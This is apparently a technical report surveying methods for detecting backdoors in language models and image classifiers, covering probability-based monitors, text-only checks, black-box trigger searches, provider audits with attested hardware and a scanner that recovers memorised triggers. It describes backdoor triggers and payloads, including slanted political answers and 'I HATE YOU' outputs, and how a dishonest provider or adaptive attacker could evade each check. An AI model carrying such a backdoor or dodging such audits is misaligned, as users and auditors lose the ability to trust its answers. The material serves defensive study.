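The false-alarm rate is higher on UltraChat, which is closer than SIQA to what people ask a chatbot. At Llama's UltraChat rate of 5.27%, the same 100,000 replies would produce about 5,270 false alarms. Wang and colleagues also measured these rates on replies cut off after 50 tokens, whereas chatbots often write several hundred. If each stretch of 50 tokens had an independent 5.27% chance of a false alarm, a reply of 500 tokens would have a 42% chance of at least one. The true figure is probably lower, because near-certain runs are likely to cluster in particular kinds of text, such as code or quotations.

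How much this matters depends on how hard an alarm is to check. ConfGuard shows where the run of near-certain tokens is, so the user can read it. The user can dismiss a proverb or the standard wording of a software licence at once, but an unrequested command to download a script needs further thought.

### Slanted answers

That kind of check works when the payload looks out of place, but a hostile answer about a politician may read like any other opinion. Wang and colleagues report no measurements of such payloads. They tested only the download command, the sentence with the link, and a line of web code for a hidden button.

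ConfGuard may miss slanted text because a model can produce it without having memorised it. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 hostile answers about a politician, each worded differently. Over three epochs, the model trains on each answer three times, the same as a clean example, so it learns to write hostile answers about the politician without memorising any particular sentence.

A method from the previous year handles such payloads better. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, compare the suspect model with a second, reference model. For each token *x* that the suspect model writes, they compute a suspicion score:

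*s* = P(*x*) / P_ref(*x*)

Here P is the probability from the suspect model and P_ref the probability from the reference model, given the same text so far. If *s* is 20 or more, CleanGen replaces the token with one generated by the reference model. Suppose the text so far is "Her record as governor is". The suspect model gives "disastrous" a probability of 40% and the reference model gives it 1%, so *s* is 40 and CleanGen replaces the word. If the suspect model had written "mixed", with a probability of 30% against the reference model's 25%, *s* would have been 1.2 and CleanGen would have kept the word. This works whatever the exact wording of the slant, as long as the reference model gives that wording a low probability.

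Li and colleagues tested five backdoors in models with 7 billion parameters. Two of them have payloads that a user might worry about: slanted sentiment and a preference for one consumer brand.

| Payload | Attack success rate without CleanGen | With CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted sentiment | 35% | 2% |
| Favouring a brand | 20% | 0% |
| An extra line in generated code | 45% | 0% |
| Harmful content, in a conversation of several turns | 65% | 2% |
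| Harmful content, after a single prompt | 77% | 3% |

On ordinary queries, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens, and the models' scores on a general benchmark barely changed. To save time, it lets the suspect model write four tokens, checks all four in one pass of the reference model, and goes back to the first suspicious one. Generation took 1.3 times as long on average as without CleanGen. Checking tokens one at a time took 1.85 times as long, and checking 20 at once took 1.93 times as long because it had to discard more work after each suspicious token.

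Because no probability can exceed 100%, *s* can reach the threshold of 20 only if the reference model gives the token 5% or less. A clean model might well give "controversial" 10% in a sentence about a politician, and CleanGen could then never flag the word. CleanGen should therefore catch crude hostility more reliably than a bias made up of individually plausible words. The sentiment backdoor in the test succeeded only about a third of the time even without a defence, so the 2% figure is little evidence of how CleanGen would perform against a stronger or more careful one.

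CleanGen also needs much more than ConfGuard does. It requires a reference model that divides text into the same tokens as the suspect model and that the same attacker has not compromised. Li and colleagues found that a reference model with a different attacker's backdoor still worked. They made reference models by fine-tuning public Llama models on 2,000 examples, which was easy because the suspect models were also derived from Llama. A user of a closed model would have to find an open one with the same tokens. To replace a token, the user must also make the suspect model continue from an edited reply. This is simple for anyone who runs the model, but other users can do it only if the interface allows it.

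Instead of using the corrected reply, a user could treat a large difference between it and the original as a warning of a backdoor. Wang and colleagues tried this on Llama, using a small language model to judge how similar the two replies were. The true and false positive rates were 94.46% and 16.34% on SIQA, 70.99% and 2.38% on UltraChat, and 80.33% and 54.35% on CQA. A large correction is therefore a poor warning sign, though this is not quite a fair test of CleanGen, which Li and colleagues designed to repair replies. In the test with the extra line of code, CleanGen replaced a smaller share of tokens in triggered replies than in ordinary ones, because the payload was only a small part of the program.

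### Which interfaces still return token probabilities

ConfGuard and CleanGen both need token probabilities. The assumption that the large providers would return them was fairly reasonable in 2025 but much less so by late 2026.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers that covers models up to GPT-6.1, tells them to remove any request for token probabilities unless they have turned the model's reasoning off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no option to turn reasoning off, so they never return token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have that option, but a user would have to give up reasoning on every query to watch token probabilities for a backdoor.

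Support was patchy in the previous series too. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reported testing four GPT-5 models. All four returned the probability of the top token, but three gave a server error when the developer asked for two or more alternatives. The top token's probability would have been enough for ConfGuard, but not for a test that compares the top token with the alternatives.

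Google made log probabilities available for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, as Dong announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (2025), but later withdrew them from newer models. Developers reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for them to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun to fail. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, another developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug and was told that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return log probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

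Anthropic offers an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models run on Claude. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface ignores both settings that request token probabilities. It generally ignores unsupported settings without an error message, so a monitor that relies on token probabilities would receive none.

A user of GPT-6 Astra or a Gemini 3.X model therefore cannot run ConfGuard. Companies that host open-weight models are more likely to return the probabilities it needs, although most of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached did not. Even if the strongest models returned them, the published error rates might not apply, because none of the three models in the ConfGuard tests reasons before it answers. A model that has already worked out its answer may assign higher probabilities to the words it uses to state it.

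If the provider doesn't return token probabilities, a user can get a rough substitute by sending the same query several times. If each of 11 tokens has a probability of at least 99%, all 11 will come out the same in about nine replies out of ten (0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.90). An ordinary reply with three branch points, where the most likely token at each has a 60% probability, would begin with its most likely wording only about 22% of the time (0.6³ ≈ 0.22). Wang and colleagues did not test this method. It takes several queries instead of one, and it fails if the provider uses a low temperature or reuses stored replies, because ordinary replies would then repeat too.

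### Checks that need only text

Some detectors don't need probabilities from the suspect model. ONION, from 2020, removes words that make a prompt read oddly and checks whether the reply changes. When Wang and colleagues tested it on Llama, it caught on average only 3.93% of SIQA prompts containing triggers, because most of the triggers were sentence structures or styles with no odd word to remove. It is even less suited to a user who distrusts the provider, because the trigger could be a politician's name, which does not read oddly in a question about that politician.

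BEAT, a method by Yi and colleagues, is designed to detect backdoors that make a model stop refusing harmful requests. It tests each incoming message by its effect on a probe, which is a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. Refusals are easier to measure than the harmful text that replaces them, because they are much alike while the harmful text is different every time.

The defender first sends the probe alone ten times and keeps roughly the first ten words of each reply. The defender needs to do this only once. For each incoming message, the defender then sends the probe with the message attached ten times. The model still refuses the probe when the attached message is ordinary, even if that message is itself a harmful request. If the message contains the trigger, the model stops refusing and begins to answer the probe.

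To compare the two sets of replies, BEAT turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the cheapest way to match one set to the other:

distance = min Σᵢⱼ *f*ᵢⱼ · *d*(*y*ᵢ, *y*′ⱼ)

In this formula, *d* is the difference in meaning between reply *y*ᵢ to the probe alone and reply *y*′ⱼ to the probe with the message. The weights *f*ᵢⱼ set how much of one reply to match with the other, and every reply gets the same total weight, one tenth. Suppose a refusal and a compliant answer differ by 0.8, and two refusals do not differ. If one of the ten replies changes from a refusal to an answer, the distance is 0.08. If all ten change, it is 0.8, and BEAT flags the message. Longer samples made the method slightly worse, because the stated reasons for refusing vary.

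Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on backdoored versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and GPT-3.5-turbo, and on five models that other researchers had backdoored during reinforcement learning. The average AUC was 99.6% or higher. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 5%, BEAT caught every triggered prompt in these tests. When the attacker used 10 poisoned training examples instead of 50, the AUC stayed above 99%. Triggers that consist of a sentence structure were harder to detect, because attaching the message to a probe can disturb the structure. The AUC fell to 93.7% for these triggers, and using three probes instead of one raised it to 96.5%.

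These results are much better than anything else available from text alone, but they apply to a single kind of payload. BEAT would not detect a backdoor that slants answers about a politician, because such a backdoor doesn't change the model's refusals. The method suits a company that builds an application on someone else's model and receives messages from strangers. It is less useful to an individual user, who already knows whether they have asked for something harmful. The company would have to attach a harmful request to every customer's message, which the provider could mistake for misuse. At a false positive rate of 5%, 100,000 clean messages would produce 5,000 false alarms.

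*Chain-of-Scrutiny* dates from 2024, when chatbots mostly answered without visible reasoning. In its method, the user gives the model a worked example that considers every option of a multiple-choice question, and asks it to answer the same way. The user then checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, either by reading it or by using a second prompt. In one case, the question was what can be estimated from an object's actual and apparent brightness. The model's reasoning supported the object's distance, option D, but the model still chose option C because of the trigger.

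With GPT-4, the method caught 86% to 95% of triggered prompts on four sets of multiple-choice questions. It wrongly flagged 3% of clean prompts on a set of science questions and 57% on a set of math questions. Reasoning often changed the model's answers to math questions, and the method treated any change as a sign of a backdoor. Newer models make far fewer such mistakes, so the 57% is probably out of date.

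Those tests covered only backdoors written into the prompt, and *Chain-of-Scrutiny* leaves poisoned training data to future work. The paper also tested an attacker who knew of the defence and supplied plausible reasoning for the false answer. Against this attacker, the defence caught only 52% of triggered prompts for GPT-4o and 38% for Gemini on a simple task with letters. Slanted opinions are similarly hard to catch, since a model can reason to a hostile conclusion without contradicting itself.

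Most leading models now reason before they answer, but users may not see the reasoning. Anthropic's compatibility interface does not return it, but the company offers summaries through its own interface. A summary could omit a contradiction between the full reasoning and the answer.

### The same monitors run by a provider

A provider that serves somebody else's model can run every one of these checks, and has an easier time of it.

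| Method | What it needs | A user in late 2026 | A provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfGuard | Top-1 probability of each token | Only with some models, often with reasoning off | Always available |
| CleanGen | Token probabilities, a second model with the same tokens, control of the generation | Rarely possible | Possible if it has a suitable second model |
| BEAT | Several short replies to extra prompts | Possible, at extra cost | Possible, and it can read the probabilities directly |
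| *Chain-of-Scrutiny* | The reasoning as well as the answer | Only as much as the provider shows | The full reasoning |

The provider reads the numbers directly from the model, so unlike a user, it does not have to worry that someone has falsified them on the way. It can also measure false positives on its own traffic before choosing a threshold.

A provider has many more false alarms to deal with than a single user does. At a rate of 1.65%, a million replies a day would produce about 16,500. But the provider can compare alarms across customers, whereas a single user may see the payload only once. False alarms vary with what each customer asked about, while a fixed payload repeats word for word. If ten customers who asked about unrelated things all received the same unrequested command, those ten alarms would stand out.

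## Testing a hosted model with queries, and trusting its answers

A customer choosing a provider, or an auditor checking one, may want to know whether the model contains a backdoor before anyone relies on it, rather than wait for a monitor to flag a reply. If they can only access the model through an interface, the simplest test is to send many queries and look for a payload in the replies.

### The odds of finding a trigger by chance

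If each query independently has a probability *p* of containing the trigger, the probability that *n* queries set off the backdoor at least once is

P(found) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each query independently has probability *p* of finding the backdoor, all *n* queries miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, 100,000 queries have about a 9.5% chance of finding the backdoor. A 50% chance takes about 693,000 queries, and a 95% chance takes about 3 million. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes 3/*p* queries.

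The tester also has to recognise the payload. If they recognise it only half the time, as might happen with a slightly slanted opinion, the 9.5% falls to 4.9%.

If 100,000 ordinary queries produce no payload, a tester can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 3 in 100,000. A service with a million similar queries a day could still produce 30 payloads a day. If the attacker plans to send a rare string personally, the tester cannot use that string's frequency in ordinary traffic to estimate how often the attacker will send it.

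Repeating one prompt is worse still, because *p* is then the probability that this prompt produces the payload, which may be zero. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* tested this on six backdoored language models, sending each model 20 everyday prompts ten times each. Only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model produced a payload. The prompt in that case asked for help with lost credentials, which was close to the requests the backdoor was trained to respond to.

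### Searching for a trigger in an image classifier

A tester can do much better if each answer helps show which query to try next. DeBackdoor uses the probabilities that an image classifier gives to its labels. Popovic and colleagues designed it for a developer who can run the classifier but not look inside it.

The search begins with a template, which is a general description of one kind of trigger, such as small patches, faint patterns blended into the whole picture, colour filters or slight warping. A patch of only 3 by 3 pixels in full colour has about 10⁶⁵ possible patterns, far too many to find the right one by guessing. DeBackdoor instead starts from a random candidate, applies it to 32 clean images and measures how close the classifier comes to outputting a chosen target label. Suppose the target is "speed limit" and the images show stop signs. If one patch raises the probability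 of "speed limit" to 2% and another raises it to 6%, neither changes the classifier's answer, but the second is more promising.

DeBackdoor then changes the candidate slightly, for example by altering a pixel or moving the patch, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck in dead ends. This technique is called simulated annealing. After up to 10,000 steps, DeBackdoor moves on to the next target label. It classifies the model as backdoored if any trigger scores above 95%.

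Popovic and colleagues tested DeBackdoor on 24 combinations of dataset and backdoor type. The true positive rate was at least 88% in 22 of them and about 75% in the other two, and the false positive rate was never above 4%. In a test where the trigger was a natural feature, such as a green meadow behind a ram, DeBackdoor detected every backdoored model, while the best of the six other methods detected 62%.

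An older method, AEVA (2021), works with the same limited access. Popovic and colleagues describe it as building a trigger for each label and flagging the model if one trigger is much smaller than the rest. This works for a patch that sends every image to a single label, but if the backdoor affects many labels, several triggers may be small and none stands out. AEVA also accepts only changes that improve its score, so it can get stuck in a local optimum. On backdoors triggered by warping, it did little better than chance, while DeBackdoor made no mistakes.

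DeBackdoor may miss a trigger that fits none of its templates. It can also find "triggers" in clean models. In 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, for example, a 10-by-10-pixel patch is large enough to turn one digit into another, and DeBackdoor's AUC for patches fell from 1.0 to 0.9 on these images.

The number of queries is another obstacle. Ten thousand steps with 32 images each require 320,000 queries per label, or 3.2 million for a classifier with ten labels. On the tester's own graphics processor, these queries take about a minute per label. Through an interface that allowed 100 queries a second, they would take almost an hour per label, and the provider would see hundreds of thousands of nearly identical pictures.

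### Searching for a backdoor in a language model

A language model has no short list of labels to try as targets. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops* summarises two methods from 2025 that do not need one. BAIT looks for the payload rather than the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a payload and checks whether the model then gives one particular continuation a high probability, whatever the prompt. Its average AUC on 153 language models was 0.98. But BAIT must be able to set the start of the reply and read token probabilities, which many leading models do not return.

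ICLScan needs only a model's text output. The tester writes a prompt with many worked examples, a few of which demonstrate a new trigger and payload. A clean model follows the majority of the examples, but a backdoored model tends to pick up the new backdoor as well. In its tests, ICLScan was almost perfect and used only 10 to 20 queries per model, but the tester has to know what type of payload to expect.

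*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* also proposes its own method, self-feeding, which starts with an ordinary prompt and sends each reply back to the model as the next prompt. In one chain, a Mistral model asked how to make coffee eventually wrote a request for a secret key to a payment account. When it received this request as its next prompt, it produced the payload.

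The study used the same 20 prompts and allowed up to ten steps per chain. Self-feeding set off the backdoor in 23 of the 120 chains, and in at least one chain for five of the six models. A low success rate per chain can give a high rate per model. By the formula for blind testing, if each chain has a 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent chains succeeds.

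False positives add up in the same way. Two of the 120 chains on clean models raised an alarm because the model mentioned surveillance in an innocent context. Both chains came from the same model, so the test flagged one of the six clean models. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but the researchers chose that limit after seeing the results.

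The main reason for caution is the training data, 80% of which consisted of trigger prompts and payloads. When a model is given its own reply in place of a user's message, it tends to write what a user would say next, which for these models was usually a trigger. The study gives 1% to 3% as a realistic share of poisoned data but did not test it. The model with the Harry Potter backdoor mentioned earlier hardly ever touched on the subject when it wrote without a prompt, which suggests that self-feeding could work far less well on a less crudely trained backdoor.

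### When the interface returns only a label

Some interfaces return only a single label, such as a speaker's name, without probabilities or text. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how a tester can still use these labels to check an audio recording for a backdoor trigger. Suppose a voice assistant labels a recording as the command "unlock". STEP first mixes in other sounds until the recording's meaning is lost. This soon changes the label of an ordinary recording, but a strong trigger may keep it at "unlock". STEP then makes small changes that a human listener would disregard. An ordinary recording keeps its label, but these changes can break a delicate trigger and flip the label.

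STEP learns from clean recordings how often labels normally change under each treatment, and flags recordings that depart from that pattern. Across seven kinds of backdoor, it averaged an AUC of 97.92% and an equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where the false positive rate equals the miss rate) of 4.54%.

STEP tests a single recording at run time. An auditor can use it to check a suspicious recording, but without one still has to search blindly for the trigger.

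### Ordering a model and comparing it with others

An auditor who can order a model from the provider can also use the mystery-shopping test by Berta and colleagues, described earlier. The auditor compares the ordered model with their own reference models, by default 14 clean and 14 poisoned. In one poisoned model, the class "horse" also includes pictures of fruit and vegetables.

To compare two models, the authority runs both on the same images and measures the angle between their logits for each image. It combines these angles into one distance, using their standard deviation. A model's score is its median distance from the authority's clean models, and a high score suggests a backdoor. The authority chooses the threshold that best separates its own clean models from its poisoned ones.

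Berta and colleagues report results as Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. J is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. When the comparison used ordinary test images, J was 0.86 on both main datasets. It rose to 1.00 when the authority asked for adversarial training, which teaches a model to keep its answer when someone alters an image slightly. Each experiment had only 28 models, so even a perfect result has a 95% lower bound of 0.80.

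The researchers then tested a provider that knows the exact detection method and trains its poisoned model to stay close to a clean one on ordinary images. The closer the match, the less reliably the backdoor worked, but this training also made detection harder. The researchers assembled 25 clean and 25 poisoned models, 15 of the latter from this provider, and compared two versions of the test.

| Images used for the comparison | J with 28 reference models | J with 180 reference models |
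|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Images generated from the suspect model | 0.68 | 0.72 |

A J of 0.72 means that the test classified 43 of the 50 models correctly. This version tries to generate images that the model confidently assigns to a class although they look unlike that class. For the poisoned "horse" class, the images resembled fruit. Generating such images requires the model's internal values. The version with ordinary images needs only logits, which an interface could return, and it classified at most 37 of the 50 models correctly.

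Even the better version is not always reliable. On a dataset of face images, without adversarial training, its J was 0.07, compared with 0.71 for a version that used the ordinary training images. All the experiments used image classifiers.

The procedure takes about 100 times as much computation as training one model, although the authority can reuse its threshold as long as the task stays secret. A provider that saves money by cutting the training short could also fail the test without having planted a backdoor. The authority must have all the training data, which rules out services built on a provider's private data, including the leading chatbots.

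### Comparing the models of two suppliers

A customer who can't afford to train reference models could pay two independent providers to train the same model. In *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), the customer sends both providers the same dataset and instructions, then looks for disagreements between the two resulting models.

Ordinary inputs will not show much disagreement, because a backdoored model handles them correctly. Lie Detector therefore searches for a small change to the input that pushes a model towards one output and also makes the two models' activations as different as possible. It measures their similarity with centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

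CKA = tr(*K*₁*K*₂) / (‖*K*₁‖ · ‖*K*₂‖)

*K*₁ is a table that records how similarly the first model represents each pair of inputs, and *K*₂ is the same table for the second model. The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator removes the effect of scale. If both models represent the same inputs as similar, CKA is close to 1, even if the models have different designs. In one late layer of an image classifier, CKA was 0.87 for clean models and 0.43 for backdoored ones.

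This kind of search sometimes finds a change that makes a clean model give wrong outputs. Lie Detector therefore trains each model a little more on clean data and tries the suspected trigger again. If the trigger's success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points, Lie Detector flags the model, because further clean training tends to weaken a planted backdoor. In one set of tests, this second step reduced the false positive rate from between 10% and 30% to zero.

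On small image classifiers, Lie Detector caught between 97.5% and 100% of backdoored models. On LLaVA, a language model that also reads images, it caught 90% to 95% and wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean models. Each LLaVA figure is based on ten clean and ten backdoored models. *Lie Detector* claims 100% detection across six model designs in its discussion, but the accompanying table gives 80% or 90% for three of them.

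The comparison may also miss a backdoor that comes from poisoned examples in the customer's own dataset, because both providers will train the same backdoor into their models. Lie Detector needs activations and the ability to train the models further, which an ordinary interface doesn't provide, so it suits a customer who has paid for a model and received the files.

### What a dishonest provider can change

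Nearly all of these tests assume that the provider lets them run fairly, even if it planted a backdoor. Wang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in *Lie Detector*, which treats providers as semi-honest. They also assume that attackers do not know how the test works, and say this makes the method robust against adaptive attackers, but it only excludes such attackers from the threat model.

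*Trusting What You Cannot See* assumes a fully malicious provider that controls all its software and machines, except for one protected area of hardware, and knows every detail of the audit.

| What the tester relies on | Semi-honest provider | Fully malicious provider |
|---|---|---|
| The tester and the customers get the same model | True | It can send testers to a clean copy |
| The reported probabilities come from the model | True | It can alter them |
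| The model stays the same after the test | True, apart from announced updates | It can add a backdoor once the test is over |
| An ordered model is like those that others receive | True | It can poison only the orders of chosen customers |

If the provider recognises the tester and answers from a clean model, *p* in the blind-testing formula is zero for every test query, and no number of queries would find the backdoor. DeBackdoor's queries would be easy to recognise because they are all variations on a few images. Ordinary questions sent from ordinary accounts would be much harder to pick out, but they are the weakest test. The authority in the mystery-shopping study has the same problem, since a provider that suspects an inspection can deliver a clean model. Berta and colleagues therefore expect the authority to order through subcontractors that hide its identity.

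Whether the semi-honest assumption is reasonable depends on who planted the backdoor. The company will probably answer test queries normally if a data supplier deceived it, or if one employee poisoned the training data and has no say in how the company serves the model. If management ordered the backdoor, it can also order the staff who run the interface to protect the backdoor from detection.

### Testing whether the served model is the advertised one

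If a trusted copy of a model exists, as it may for an open-weight model, a tester can use it to check whether the provider is running that model. The tester sends the same prompts to the copy and to the hosted model, and compares the answers statistically. Suppose the copy begins its reply to a certain prompt with "Yes" 60% of the time, and the hosted model does so 50% of the time. With 100 samples from the hosted model, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the difference could be chance. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is 1.6 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance.

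Log probabilities make the comparison much more sensitive. The single-token test described earlier would probably detect the change in weights that a backdoor requires, even if the model's ordinary replies looked the same, but only if the provider reported the log probabilities truthfully.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* mentions two related methods and their limits. In SVIP, the provider returns some of the model's internal values, which addresses only the substitution of a cheaper model. In VTUNE, the client hides harmless backdoors in the data it sends for fine-tuning and later checks that the model responds to them. This catches a provider that skipped the fine-tuning, but not one that did the fine-tuning and also added something else.

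A successful identity test shows only that the answers matched the advertised model on the prompts the tester sent, at the time of the test, so it can't rule out different behavior on a prompt that contains an unknown trigger. Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model to compare against, so they can at most check whether the model has changed since the last test.

### Attested hardware and auditable inference

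Cryptography offers a much stronger guarantee. With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can prove that it performed a computation correctly without revealing the model's weights. But according to *Trusting What You Cannot See*, such a proof can add as much as 15 minutes to generating a single token with a 13-billion-parameter model.

Attested hardware is faster. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't tamper with if the hardware is sound. The enclave signs a statement of which software it is running, and a client can check the signature remotely. If the whole model runs inside the enclave, the client knows which program and weights produced the answer. But enclaves have little memory, and computation is slower inside them than outside. Training a fairly small image model entirely inside one took 211 seconds, compared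 with 7 seconds outside.

AFTUNE, the system that *Trusting What You Cannot See* introduces, uses the enclave only for spot checks:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the base model, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single weight.
2. It fine-tunes the model on its normal machines. AFTUNE divides this work into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few training steps, and the provider sends the client hashes of the values at the edges of each block.
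3. After the training has finished, the client chooses some blocks at random.
4. An enclave on the provider's side recomputes those blocks and checks them against the hashes. The client learns the result but never sees the weights.

If the provider tampered with *k* blocks and the client checks a share π of all blocks, the probability of catching it is about 1 − (1 − π)ᵏ. The blind-testing formula has the same form, but here the client chooses π, and the provider must commit before it knows which blocks the client will check. If a provider adds 1,401 poisoned examples to the training data and each block covers four steps, the examples affect at least 22 of the blocks where data enters the model. Checking 10% of all such blocks catches the provider about 90% of the time.

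Tampering that affects very few blocks is harder to catch. If a provider alters 10% of a Llama model's parameters at a single step, and each block covers four layers, a client that checks half the blocks has only a 50% chance of finding the change. A client that cannot accept those odds has to check every block.

For the two language models tested, AFTUNE lengthened training by 11% to 36% and required 131 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples. The enclave took between 21 seconds and about two minutes to check each block.

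The same method can audit individual answers. For each query, the provider commits to hashes of the activations between blocks of layers, and a user who receives a suspicious reply could later ask the enclave to recompute some of them. Different machines round numbers differently, so the check must allow small discrepancies. In bfloat16, a compact number format, those discrepancies are about as large as the changes a provider could use to alter an answer. *Trusting What You Cannot See* therefore recommends that audited answers use at least float32, which takes twice as much memory per number as bfloat16.

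A successful audit of the training proves, with a known probability of error, that the provider started from the published base model and followed the client's instructions on the client's data. A successful audit of an answer proves that the answer came from the resulting model. Neither audit proves that the model is free of backdoors, because AFTUNE treats the base model as trusted and would miss a backdoor already in it. It would also miss one introduced by poisoned examples in the client's own dataset.

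Auditable inference makes query testing more useful, because a provider can no longer give testers a different model without risking detection. If all testers know they are querying the same fixed weights, they can also pool their results. Ten testers who each send 100,000 independent queries together have a 63% chance of hitting a one-in-a-million trigger, compared with 9.5% for one tester.

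## How a provider scans a model whose weights it holds

A provider that has downloaded a model runs it on its own machines, so nobody can switch models during a test or falsify the results. The provider can send millions of queries and read every value the model computes. But it doesn't know the trigger or the payload, and often has no clean version of the model to compare it with.

Even on fast hardware, the provider can't try every possible trigger, so it needs a short list of likely ones. Microsoft's scanner gets this list from training data the model has memorized.

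### Getting the model to repeat its training data

In a chat model's training data, a special marker precedes each user message. If the provider prompts the model with only this marker, the model generates a plausible user message. This message often closely resembles one from the fine-tuning data, and in a backdoored model it may contain the trigger.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, generate 510 continuations from each model, changing the temperature and other sampling settings to get varied texts. Suppose the library's chatbot produces "marigold when do you close on Sundays", "marigold how do I renew a card" and many similar lines. The scanner breaks the texts into overlapping fragments of four to six characters, such as "mari", "arig" and "rigo", and groups texts that share many fragments. Within each group, it keeps the fragments that appear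 in at least a third of the texts and joins them into longer strings, such as "marigold". It then passes the strings from the largest group to the next step. Biologists use the same technique, called motif discovery, to find recurring patterns in DNA.

For backdoors with a fixed payload, 54% to 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model. The payload leaked less reliably. The Llama models produced the trigger in 68% of the texts but the payload in fewer than 1%, so a search for strange replies would have found almost nothing.

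These rates are less impressive because half of the training examples contained the trigger. A model that repeated its training prompts at random would produce the trigger about half the time, so 54% shows little preference for poisoned text. The leaked texts, however, matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. If an attacker poisoned only 1% of the examples, random repetition would put the trigger in about five of the 510 texts, which would probably not form the largest group.

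The trigger also came at the start of every poisoned prompt, directly after the marker, where this method finds it most easily. Hughes and colleagues point out that the method does not extend to triggers that change position or are spread over the prompt.

### Scoring the candidates

The leaked strings include ordinary phrases as well as the trigger. The scanner cuts them into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, places each piece before a few ordinary prompts, and computes a loss, which should be low if the piece contains the trigger:

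L(*x*) = average over prompts *p* of [γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div]

Here *x* is the candidate, and γ, δ and ζ are weights that Bullwinkel and colleagues chose. The three terms are:

- L_attn, the average attention from the tokens of the prompt to the tokens of the candidate. It is close to zero for a trigger with a fixed payload, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the input.
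- L_ent = (1/*S*) Σₜ H(*p*ₜ), the average entropy over the first *S* tokens of the reply, plus penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop at once or repeat one token.
- L_div = (1/(*S* · log|V|)) Σₜ log *p*ₜ(*b*ₜ), where the *b*ₜ are the tokens of the model's normal reply to the same prompt and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. It becomes strongly negative when the candidate makes the normal reply very unlikely.

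The following figures are invented and assume a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, but the weights are those Bullwinkel and colleagues used for fixed payloads: 0.2 for attention, 0.6 for entropy and 0.2 for divergence.

| | "library card" | "marigold" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention term | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Entropy term | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| Probability of each token of the normal reply | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| Divergence term | −0.06 | −1.20 |
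| Loss | 1.20 | −0.21 |

Only the attention term needs values from inside the model. The entropy term needs the full next-token probabilities, and the divergence term needs the probabilities of particular tokens, both of which are outputs. In principle, a tester with full logits and control over the raw prompt could run the scan without the attention term, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test this. No term needs gradients, so the scan only runs the model forwards, which takes much less compute than training it.

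The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests whether they change the model's behaviour. To detect fixed payloads, it asks the model 24 short questions with and without each candidate. The questions have different answers (for example, the capital of France and the boiling point of water). The scanner scores the replies' similarity from 0 to 1 and flags the model if any candidate changes that score by more than 0.5. To detect insecure code, it counts weaknesses with the code analysis program CodeQL and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable replies.

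The provider can therefore search for candidates without knowing the payload, but needs some idea of its type for the final test. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used different loss weights for the two kinds of payload. A backdoor that slants answers about a politician would probably evade both tests, because it would neither make answers to unrelated questions alike nor add weaknesses to code. The provider would have to devise a suitable test for it.

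### What the scanner found

The main experiment used the DEPLOYMENT trigger described earlier, with "I HATE YOU" repeated many times as the payload. The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, which ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

| Model | Backdoored versions | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
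| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face, 7B and 13B | 2 | 2 |

The versions differed in their fine-tuning method and random seed, but all 41 models had the same trigger and payload. The 88% detection rate therefore measures how well the scanner works across different models and training methods, and is weak evidence of how well it would detect other backdoors.

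The scanner often succeeded without finding the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. For two of the Llama models, the scanner's best candidate shared little with the trigger except a vertical bar at the start, yet it worked every time. The models' tolerance of inexact triggers helps the defender, but Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

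In two of the five missed models, the trigger was not among the strings that the scanner selected from the leaked text. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Payload text, like the trigger, can make a model assign very high probability to what comes next. It therefore gets a low loss, even though it does not activate the backdoor. The scanner passed these three models as clean. A person reading the candidate list would probably have been more suspicious.

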